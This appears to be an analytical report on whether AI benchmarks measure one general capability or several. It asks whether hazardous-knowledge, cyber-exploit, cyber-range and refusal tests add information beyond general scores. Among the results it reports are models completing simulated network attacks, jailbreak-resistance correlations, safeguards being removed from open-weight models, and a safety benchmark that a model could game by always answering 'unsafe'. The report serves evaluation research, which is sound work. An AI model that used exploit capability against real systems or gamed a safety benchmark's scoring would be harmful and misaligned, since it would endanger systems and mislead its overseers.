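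Real data can come close to this pattern. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed twelve benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.79 and found that the first two eigenvalues were 9.53 and 0.91. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, so it keeps one here. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers of the same size as the real one, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues of the same rank from the random tables. For Zhu's data, the thresholds for the first two factors were 1.79 and 1.57, so parallel analysis also kept one. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs model fit against complexity, selected four factors for the same scores.

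### Between one factor and eight

Zhu describes two early studies. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between test scores. Their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), the usual measure of size. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, and that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "achievement" rather than "intelligence".

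Later studies disagree more about how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept eight. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five after analyzing the difficult reasoning tasks within a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, kept one.

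| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Factors kept | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 | – |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 1 general factor | About 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | At least 85% for all eight |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of BBH | 5 | First factor: 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of total variance |
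| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | First component: 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | First component: 79.4% of total variance |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 | No factor analysis | Median rank correlation: 0.73 |

Percentages of common variance and of total variance are not directly comparable. Common variance is only the part that benchmarks share, so a factor accounts for a higher percentage of it than of the total. The percentage of common variance also depends on how many factors the analyst extracts, since a single factor accounts for 100% of it by definition. To avoid this, Zhu extracted three factors for this one calculation. The first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, or 65% of the total.

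Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, and also required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient when a study has few models and many benchmarks. A table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns would have about 18 eigenvalues above 1. Noise produces fewer such eigenvalues in real data with strong common factors, and the eight factors passed some checks, reappearing with little change when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random. But each reduced sample still contained most of the original data, including its chance patterns, so a new set of models would be a better check.

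The rule cannot explain everything, because Kearns used parallel analysis and still kept five factors. With 4,395 models, chance produces eigenvalues only slightly above 1, so parallel analysis can keep fairly small factors. The other explanations are the level of detail, the choice of models, and causes that raise all the scores together.

### Effective dimensionality

One way to avoid choosing a number of factors is to calculate how evenly the variance is spread. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, define effective dimensionality as:

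D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

In this formula the λs are the eigenvalues. D is 1 if the first component holds all the variance, and k if k components share it equally. When every pair among k benchmarks correlates at ρ, the formula reduces to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ²), which approaches 1/ρ² as k grows. At a correlation of 0.79, therefore, D cannot exceed 1.6, however many benchmarks are added. Zhu's reported eigenvalues give a D of about 1.6 for twelve benchmarks.

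Sha and Zhao applied the measure to the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 openly available models by six benchmarks. The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7 across all the models, and between 1.49 and 2.20 in seven subsets of them. Scores on BBH and the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96, so the leaderboard's average counted nearly the same information twice.

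Even when D is low, the remaining differences can matter for a particular model. When Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks, a different model came first 38% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Independent noise also raises D by spreading the variance across more components, so a high D does not prove that a benchmark measures many abilities. BigCodeBench, a set of practical coding tasks, had a D of 29, but only eight or nine of its components exceeded what chance would produce. Sha and Zhao therefore treat D as an upper bound, useful for spotting redundancy.

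The level of detail can change the result in either direction. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, and its D is 1.1 when the columns are subjects but 6.8 when they are individual questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong roughly doubles D, so about 4 is more realistic than 6.8. On a test of how well models call software functions, the second component accounted for 26% of the variance between categories but only 5% between questions. Kearns can therefore find five factors inside BBH even though the six-benchmark leaderboard that includes BBH behaves like fewer than two measurements.

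The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation. Scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, correlated at 0.50 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, because larger models do better on both tests, which hides the trade-off within the subset when models of all sizes are pooled. No single index can represent both tests well in the subset. If two tests correlate at ρ, one index can correlate with both at no more than √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.87 for the full set and 0.42 for the subset.

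Sha and Zhao caution that the negative correlation is specific to that subset. Even so, a developer who wants to know whether two tests are redundant for its next model should calculate their overlap among comparable models, because a correlation across thousands of small open models may not hold for the few at the frontier.

### Model size and release date as shared causes

Two benchmarks could measure unrelated abilities and still correlate strongly if both abilities improve every year. Epoch AI warns about this problem in its own figures. Its results for METR's time-horizon test, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart would rank the same way on nearly any benchmark. Another test in the collection, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings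 could more easily differ from those of other tests.

Kearns examined whether model size is a shared cause of benchmark scores. The average correlation among the 19 parts of BBH fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict. The dominant factor also tracked size, with an R-squared of 0.47. Kearns then transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for flattening near the maximum, and fitted a model in which size influences the underlying capabilities. The largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 72% to 41%. The transformation alone produced almost the same result, since the largest factor also held 41% in a model with no size term. How analysts scale scores can therefore considerably change how dominant a general factor appears.

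Developers rarely publish parameter counts for leading commercial models, so researchers adjust for release date instead. They predict each benchmark score from the date and analyse the residuals, the part of each score that the date doesn't predict. If two benchmarks correlate at ρ with each other and both correlate at d with the date, their residuals correlate at (ρ − d²)/(1 − d²). If ρ is 0.79 and d is 0.70, the residual correlation is 0.59. The overlap among models released at the same time would then be clearly smaller than the raw correlation of 0.79, though still substantial.

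Two studies made this adjustment and found that a large general factor remained. In Krakauer's data on 19 models, release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks. Removing its effect lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and every correlation stayed positive. Zhu found that the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just below the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance for a large effect, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7. Counting each base model once gave a drop of 24.1 points. The threshold had a weak basis, because Zhu chose it after misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of correcting for size.

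Adjusting for release date removes real progress as well as coincidence, so neither the raw nor the adjusted figure is fully correct. But a developer already knows a model's date before running any test, so by Sechrest's standard the date belongs in the baseline. In Zhu's data, release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variance in scores on benchmarks of paid work. A biology test that predicted harm only because newer models do better on everything would add little to what the date already predicts.

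### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers' methods diverged. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, with 42% of the possible scores available. Krakauer split the models into four periods and calculated the share of the variance that the first component explained across four benchmarks in each period. That share was 79% up to early 2023, 92% in the year to March 2024, 80% in the middle of 2024 and 64% from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear.

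These figures are based on three, eight, seven and four models. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.90 in the second period to 0.73 in the third, but with so few models, a difference of that size would be less than one standard error for any one pair of benchmarks. Even with seven models, random scores on four benchmarks would give the first component a share of 64% or more about one time in twenty, so we can conclude very little from the same share in the last period, which had only four models. Krakauer's parallel analysis found no second factor in any group large enough to test, and four models were too few.

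When Krakauer added the models one at a time to a single pool, the first component never fell below 90% on the four benchmarks. A test for a turning point gave a statistically significant result in early 2024, but Krakauer notes that successive pools share nearly all their models, which violates the test's assumptions. Saturation might also explain part of the decline. As the leading models approached the maximum score on older benchmarks, the differences between them shrank, and small differences correlate less reliably.

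Krakauer also removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer reads this as evidence that models trade one skill for another, but the average would have to be about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The five benchmarks load almost equally on the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero. The grouping of the benchmarks is more informative than the average. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with coding (0.53).

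The general factor may be weakening among models released close together, but there is too little evidence to establish this. Across models of different ages, it remained dominant in July 2026, when the first component explained 79.4% of the variance in Zhu's twelve benchmarks.

### One dominant factor, several useful ones

Zhu's study is the most direct attempt to find out whether a group of benchmarks adds anything to a general index. It used a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meant to resemble paid work. GDPval compares the quality of work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench sets tasks on the command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use tools to complete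 tasks such as a banking procedure. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu first looked for a separate economic factor. Under the analysis plan, after adjustment for release date, parallel analysis had to keep a factor on which all four economic benchmarks loaded at 0.40 or more, and more heavily than on any other factor. Parallel analysis kept only the general factor, so the economic benchmarks did not meet this requirement. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four loaded mainly on one of them, at 0.50 to 1.01. But a harder set of terminal tasks also loaded on that factor at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge at 0.69, so calling it "economic" would overstate how specific it is.

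Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven, first using a general index, the plain average of the eleven scores, and then using three factors calculated from the same scores. In each round, Zhu estimated the factors and weights on four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the remaining fifth. The index explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. With the variance of the scores set to 1, the factors reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or by 0.038 when Zhu counted each base model only once. For τ²-Bench alone, the interval included zero.

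Those figures come from ridge regression. Elastic net, another linear method, gave nearly the same gain, but two tree-based methods reversed the result. These methods make forecasts by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, such as those above and below a certain score. Using three factors instead of the index raised the squared error by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting. The linear result deserves more weight because the tree-based methods were less accurate than ridge regression when they used only the index, and 96 cases are few for such methods. But Zhu had not fixed the method in advance, so the benefit is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

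Several factors can improve the forecast even when parallel analysis finds only one, because the two tests set very different standards. Parallel analysis required a second factor to have an eigenvalue above 1.57, and the observed value was 0.91. A factor of that size explains about 8% of the total variance, less than one benchmark's worth, but it can still improve a forecast by a few hundredths. Zhu attributes some of the conflict to the small sample. However, even with unlimited models the threshold would fall only to 1, which is still above 0.91.

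The three factors also improved the forecasts for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The index therefore omits some finer structure found across the whole battery, including the economic benchmarks, which do not form a separate group.

A less interesting explanation is that the three factors allowed better weights. The index counts all eleven benchmarks equally, whereas a regression on three factors can give more weight to those most like the target. When the target was Terminal-Bench, the eleven included the harder set of terminal tasks. A single factor with well-chosen weights could test this explanation. But in Zhu's analysis, the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance, far less than the plain average did, so it was too poor a summary of general ability to settle the matter.

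### Why overlap cannot settle incremental validity

Zhu proposes that anyone who introduces a benchmark should run two tests on it. The first adjusts all the scores for release date, fits a factor model, and checks whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. The second withholds the new benchmark's scores and checks whether several factors from the other benchmarks predict them better than a single index does. In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a new ability to the battery, one that passes only the second shares finer structure with the existing benchmarks, and one that passes neither "is re-measuring the progress trend". The protocol is easy to run because it needs only published scores and release dates.

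A good result on the second test suggests low incremental validity, because a new benchmark that the old ones predict well has little left to add. Maimon and colleagues count it as one sign of redundancy when other tests explain more than 80% of a benchmark's variance. The 80.8% that counts in favour of Zhu's economic benchmarks would put them just over that threshold. Zhu accepts that whether they add information the others lack is a separate question, and answering it would require withholding all four together or finding an outside criterion.

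A valuable test could also fail both parts of the protocol. In the invented example of eight models, the photograph test was uncorrelated with the average of the existing tests, yet adding it removed all the remaining error from the forecast. If it was also uncorrelated with each test individually, the battery could not have predicted it, and one test cannot form a shared factor by itself. Zhu makes an exception for benchmarks that measure an ability the battery does not yet cover, and says that these need an external criterion. Tests of dangerous capabilities may often fall under this exception, because developers add them to cover what general benchmarks leave out.

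Even if we knew the overlap between two tests exactly, we could not work out from it alone how much the new one adds. In the earlier example of two tests that correlate at 0.79, the new test had a validity coefficient of 0.55 and added 0.015 to R-squared. With a coefficient of 0.47 it would add nothing, and with 0.70 it would add 0.136. The table of benchmark scores could be identical in all three cases, because it does not show how the scores relate to the criterion.

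Haznitrama and colleagues built a benchmark from psychological tests. Its overall score correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks across ten models, which suggests considerable redundancy. Its visual pattern puzzles, however, correlated at only 0.09 with that average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract reasoning. The puzzles may measure something that the standard benchmarks miss, although the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 rests on just six models. These correlations don't show whether the puzzles help to predict anything outside the tests.

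Maimon and colleagues did have an outside outcome, the ratings that people give to models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated at 0.73 with the ratings. The plain average of all the task scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86, and a single test of answering questions from several documents reached about 0.97. That last figure overstates how well the test predicts the ratings, because with so few models the best of 44 tasks will look good by luck. Some of the factors, including one for numerical precision and faithfulness to a source, were internally consistent but only weakly related to the ratings. Maimon and colleagues attribute this to raters rewarding fluency and confidence over accuracy. If so, the precision factor might still predict an outcome that depends on accurate details.

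## Do dangerous-capability tests add anything to general capability scores?

Question sets about hazardous knowledge add little to a general capability score. Harder cyber tests, in which a model must write a working exploit or attack a whole network, separate some models that score about the same on general benchmarks, but the evidence comes from a handful of models. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests overlap least with general capability. However, they measure how a model behaves, so a developer can't use them to find out what it can do.

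If a hazard test correlates at r with a general index, the index leaves 1 − r² of the variance in the test's scores unexplained, and part of that is measurement error. If the index measures general ability perfectly, the share specific to the test is the test's reliability minus r². For example, a test that correlates at 0.88 with the index has 23% of its variance unexplained. About 13 of those 23 percentage points are specific to the test if its reliability is 0.90, but fewer than three are if its reliability is 0.80.

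### Hazardous knowledge

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues were the first to systematically measure this overlap. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on a range of safety benchmarks, including WMDP, a large multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. They reversed WMDP's scoring so that a higher score meant less hazardous knowledge, which is why its correlations with capability are negative.

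| Part of WMDP | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute | Variance in ranks left by capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 | 23% |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 | 34% |
| Cyber security | −0.860 | −0.857 | 26% |

All three parts correlated more strongly with the capability score than GPQA did (0.777). GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that many evaluators use as a general benchmark. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the twelve benchmarks did. Ren and colleagues had compute estimates for 21 of the models. By Sechrest's standard, a question set is a poor addition to a battery if it adds little to what a developer already knows from the size of the training run.

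Ren and colleagues were studying a different problem, "safetywashing", which is their word for presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They concluded that WMDP is not prone to it because more capable models do worse on the reversed score. For a developer deciding whether to add the test, only the strength of the correlation matters, not its direction.

The overlap may be smaller among the models a developer would compare, because those would probably be more alike than the 26 tested, which ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The twelve general benchmarks also included medical exam questions, so the capability score already partly measured biology knowledge. With only 26 models, a 95% interval around the biology correlation runs from about −0.74 to −0.94, so the capability score could leave between 11% and 46% of the variance in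 biology scores unexplained.

A larger study, Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), reached almost the same figure. It uses item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities together with each question's difficulty and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, applied it to the results of 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Ai2 did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

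WMDP had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, which is negative again because Ai2 scored it for the lack of hazardous knowledge. Its correlation with the safety dimension was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Of the six benchmarks meant to measure general reasoning, only MMLU-Pro (0.97) and BBH (0.94) correlated more strongly with that dimension than WMDP did. General reasoning leaves about 21% of the variance in WMDP scores unexplained, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 29% if the 100 models are treated as independent.

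The study was unlikely to find a separate hazard dimension because WMDP was the only one of its 16 benchmarks that tested hazardous knowledge. Ai2 cautions that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The general-reasoning scores also came partly from the WMDP answers, which inflates the correlation somewhat. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the result describes models far weaker than those developers now test.

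Measurement error probably accounts for little of the 23% of variance in WMDP biology ranks that the general capability score leaves unexplained. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so chance in the selection of questions gives a score a standard error of at most 1.4 percentage points. If the standard deviation of scores across models were 10 points, their reliability would be about 0.98. Error in the capability score also matters, as Westfall and Yarkoni's work on imperfect baselines would suggest. If the capability score used by Ren and colleagues had a reliability of 0.95, true general ability would explain 81% of the variance in the biology ranks instead of 77%. About 17% would then be due to neither general ability nor error.

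That 17% may have nothing to do with weapons. Ai2 scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer, so part of the remainder in its data reflects refusal. Leaked questions or trouble with the answer format would also produce stable differences between models. Nobody has yet shown that the part of a hazardous-knowledge score that general capability doesn't explain predicts anything about harm.

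### Biology tasks that still discriminate

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to examine what new models can do that earlier ones could not. They found that many biology tasks no longer provide much information about current models, though others still distinguish between them. The recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

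Item response theory gives "informative" an exact meaning. In a common version, a model with ability θ passes a task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the task's difficulty and a is its power to discriminate. The information that the task provides about the model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. A task that the model passes 95% of the time provides about a fifth of that maximum, and one that it passes 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth. A new biology benchmark made mostly of such tasks would add almost nothing to a battery, whatever its subject.

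The recent gains on hard, risk-relevant tasks don't by themselves show that models have acquired a specifically biological skill, because a rise in general ability would produce the same pattern. Suppose that one general ability determines success on every task, and that a new model is one unit better than the last. If an easy task and a hard task both have a discrimination of 2, the pass rate might rise from 98.2% to 99.8% on the easy task and from 12% to 50% on the hard one. Nearly all of the improvement would be on the hard task, even though the models differed only in general ability.

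To separate the two explanations, an analyst would have to predict results on the hard tasks from a general index and check whether some models consistently do better or worse than predicted. The work by Ellison and colleagues is good evidence about where a developer should look for new information in biology, but much weaker evidence that this information goes beyond general capability. The hard tasks' relevance to risk is also a theoretical judgement that only an outside criterion, such as laboratory work by novices, could confirm.

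Even tests of practical skill quickly stop distinguishing between models. In its 2025 review of biological tests, Epoch AI found that all the publicly described benchmarks had rapidly saturated, including some designed to measure practical laboratory skills.

### An index of cyber benchmarks

Cyber security has more hard tests that anyone can inspect. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, much as Epoch AI's general index does for benchmarks on many subjects. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

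Some commentators had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 roughly equal, partly because the benchmarks in use were close to saturation. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and on CyberGym, in which a model must crash programs that have known flaws. Some of the comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The difference became clear after researchers released two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and evaluators tested the later version. Evaluators therefore learned something about the leading models from the two new benchmarks that they could not have learned from the older ones.

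Testing for cyber skill beyond general capability requires comparing a model's cyber score with the score expected of a model with the same general ability. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the cyber trend does not establish such a skill. If the model was also well ahead of the trend on general benchmarks, its cyber score may have been about what a general index would have predicted.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published figures that allow a rough version of this comparison. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Chinese company and the leading American models. In the table below, GPQA and PortBench are general tests. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. In ExploitBench, it must turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine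 into attacks of increasing power. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems. CAISI turned off the developers' system-level safeguards on the American models so that they would refuse less often.

| Model | GPQA | PortBench | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 80.1 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
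| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

Much of what ExploitBench appears to add to general capability scores may come from its difficulty, which a hard general test could also have provided. ExploitBench appears to add a great deal when GPQA is the measure of general ability, because GLM-5.2 scored within two points of Mythos Preview on GPQA but less than half as much on ExploitBench. However, PortBench, which doesn't test any attack, put the four models in the same order as ExploitBench.

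The top two models are the exception. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal on PortBench, given margins of error of about 2.5 points each. On ExploitBench they were 16.5 points apart, with margins of only 1.1 points. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CTF-Archive, but the difference could be due to chance. ExploitBench therefore seems to measure some skill in developing exploits that neither the general tests nor the other cyber test captured. This is probably the clearest evidence in the table that a test adds information beyond the general factor, but it comes from one pair of models.

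Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also test exploit development. An attacker must first find a flaw, and Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that measures how well models find flaws in source code. Counts of real discoveries are hard to interpret. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the increase may reflect spending more than the models' skill. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A hard test of finding flaws would cover a skill that the index largely leaves out, while another exploit benchmark would make the index more precise.

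### Do open-weight models lag further on cyber tests?

If cyber tests measured only general ability, a model four months behind the leaders on a general index would also be about four months behind on a cyber index. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind on its general index between January and May 2026. The latest general estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. For cyber, Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which applied a cyber index to GLM-5.3 in October.

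These figures suggest that open-weight models are weaker at cyber attacks than their general scores would predict. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite.

| Source | Lag in general capability | Lag in cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and Barry | 4 months (average, January to May 2026) | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3, October 2026) |
| CAISI | About 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) | About 4 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
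| Raschka | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026) | – |

The choice of general tests may explain the conflict. CAISI's set includes the private PortBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. If developers of open-weight models tune them for well-known public benchmarks, an index built from those benchmarks would overstate the models' general ability and make their cyber scores look low by comparison. The estimates also cover different models and months. Until someone measures both lags for the same models, using several sets of general tests, the difference between them is poor evidence that cyber tests add anything.

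### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), directly compares two kinds of cyber test. It tests models on 70 narrow tasks, each a self-contained problem in an area such as reverse engineering or web exploitation, and on cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

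Both open-weight models lagged further behind on the ranges than on the narrow tasks. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in cyber attacks.

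The most useful comparison is between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Their narrow scores were about equal, so a developer who had only those scores would have expected the two models to do equally well on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. We would expect this pattern if the range adds information to the narrow tasks, as the photograph test did in the invented example of eight models.

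There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. The lags are also coarse, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart and the difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag is therefore a single step between neighbouring models. The token limits (caps on how much text a model can process and produce) differed too, at 2.5 million per attempt on the narrow tasks and 100 million on the ranges. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the narrow limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

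AISI also cannot tell why a model stalls, which is a harder problem. The model may lack the skill to break into the next machine, or it may fail to follow a long plan. If the cause is poor planning, a cyber range could add information beyond the narrow tasks but little beyond a general index, since general benchmarks increasingly include other long tasks, such as the software tasks in METR's time-horizon test.

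Progress on long tasks has been similar in cyber and software. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the narrow cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. The similar rates make it plausible that a general ability to work for a long time accounts for much of the progress in both, but they don't prove that the tests are redundant, because two distinct skills can improve at the same speed.

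The ranges also have an advantage over the narrow tasks because the leading models do not yet solve them reliably. By May 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. On a second range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and Epoch AI notes that no other model had succeeded.

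But ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models by how often they finish. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them, a split of six to three or wider would occur about 37% of the time. If they had three successes between them, one model would get all three about 21% of the time. The average number of steps completed gives a better comparison because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

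A joint assessment from July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found larger differences. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

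Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. A developer who had run only ExploitBench might have concluded that the model could not carry out a serious attack alone. The range showed that it could, though only against a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The two tests may differ mainly in difficulty, since taking control of a modern browser engine is probably harder than getting through such a network. This might not matter much for a safety decision, because the range would still have corrected a mistaken belief about what the model could do.

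### Tests of refusal and conduct

Tests of how a model behaves relate differently to general capability than tests of what it can do. In the study by Ren and colleagues, results on three sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's refusal) had correlations of only −0.28 to −0.43 with the capability score. More capable models tended to score higher on a benchmark of knowledge about ethics (a correlation of 0.82), but they did not behave better on a benchmark of unethical behaviour in text-based games (−0.50).

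Ai2 found the same division. Six benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks correlated with the safety dimension at 0.84 to 0.91 in absolute value, but with general reasoning at no more than 0.40. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance across eight tests of refusal and truthfulness, far less than the general factor usually explains across capability benchmarks.

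Low overlap with a general index does not make these tests good additions to a dangerous-capability battery. A refusal test could help predict misuse through a company's own product, but it cannot show what the model would do for someone who had removed its safeguards, which is often easy with an open-weight model. Refusal also depends on how a request is framed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks.

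Mixing measurements of capability and willingness to comply can make either one misleading. A capability test that counts refusals as failures makes a model that often refuses look incapable. AgentHarm, which tests whether a model acting as an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, counts failed attempts as safe, so a model can look safe because it is incapable.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined AgentHarm and three other agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of these, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model could exploit the headline score by answering "unsafe" every time, which would earn it 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models that gave valid answers.

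Wang and colleagues also looked for information beyond general knowledge, which they measured with GPQA and the older benchmark MMLU. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm had a rank correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with a separate test of jailbreak resistance across 19 models. General knowledge alone had a correlation of only 0.08 with that test. This is strong evidence that the two tests share something other than general knowledge, although the interval is wide. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement does not establish that either predicts harm outside testing.

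After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that none of the three agent-safety benchmarks with enough data helped predict how often models completed ordinary customer-service tasks. The sample may have been too small to show a relationship. With about 19 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one.

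A small sample had already misled Wang and colleagues. In their first seven models, safe behaviour on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge, which suggested that models that refused harmful tasks also raised more false alarms. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other a quarter of the time. Even 18 models were too few to reveal any common structure, and parallel analysis kept no factors.

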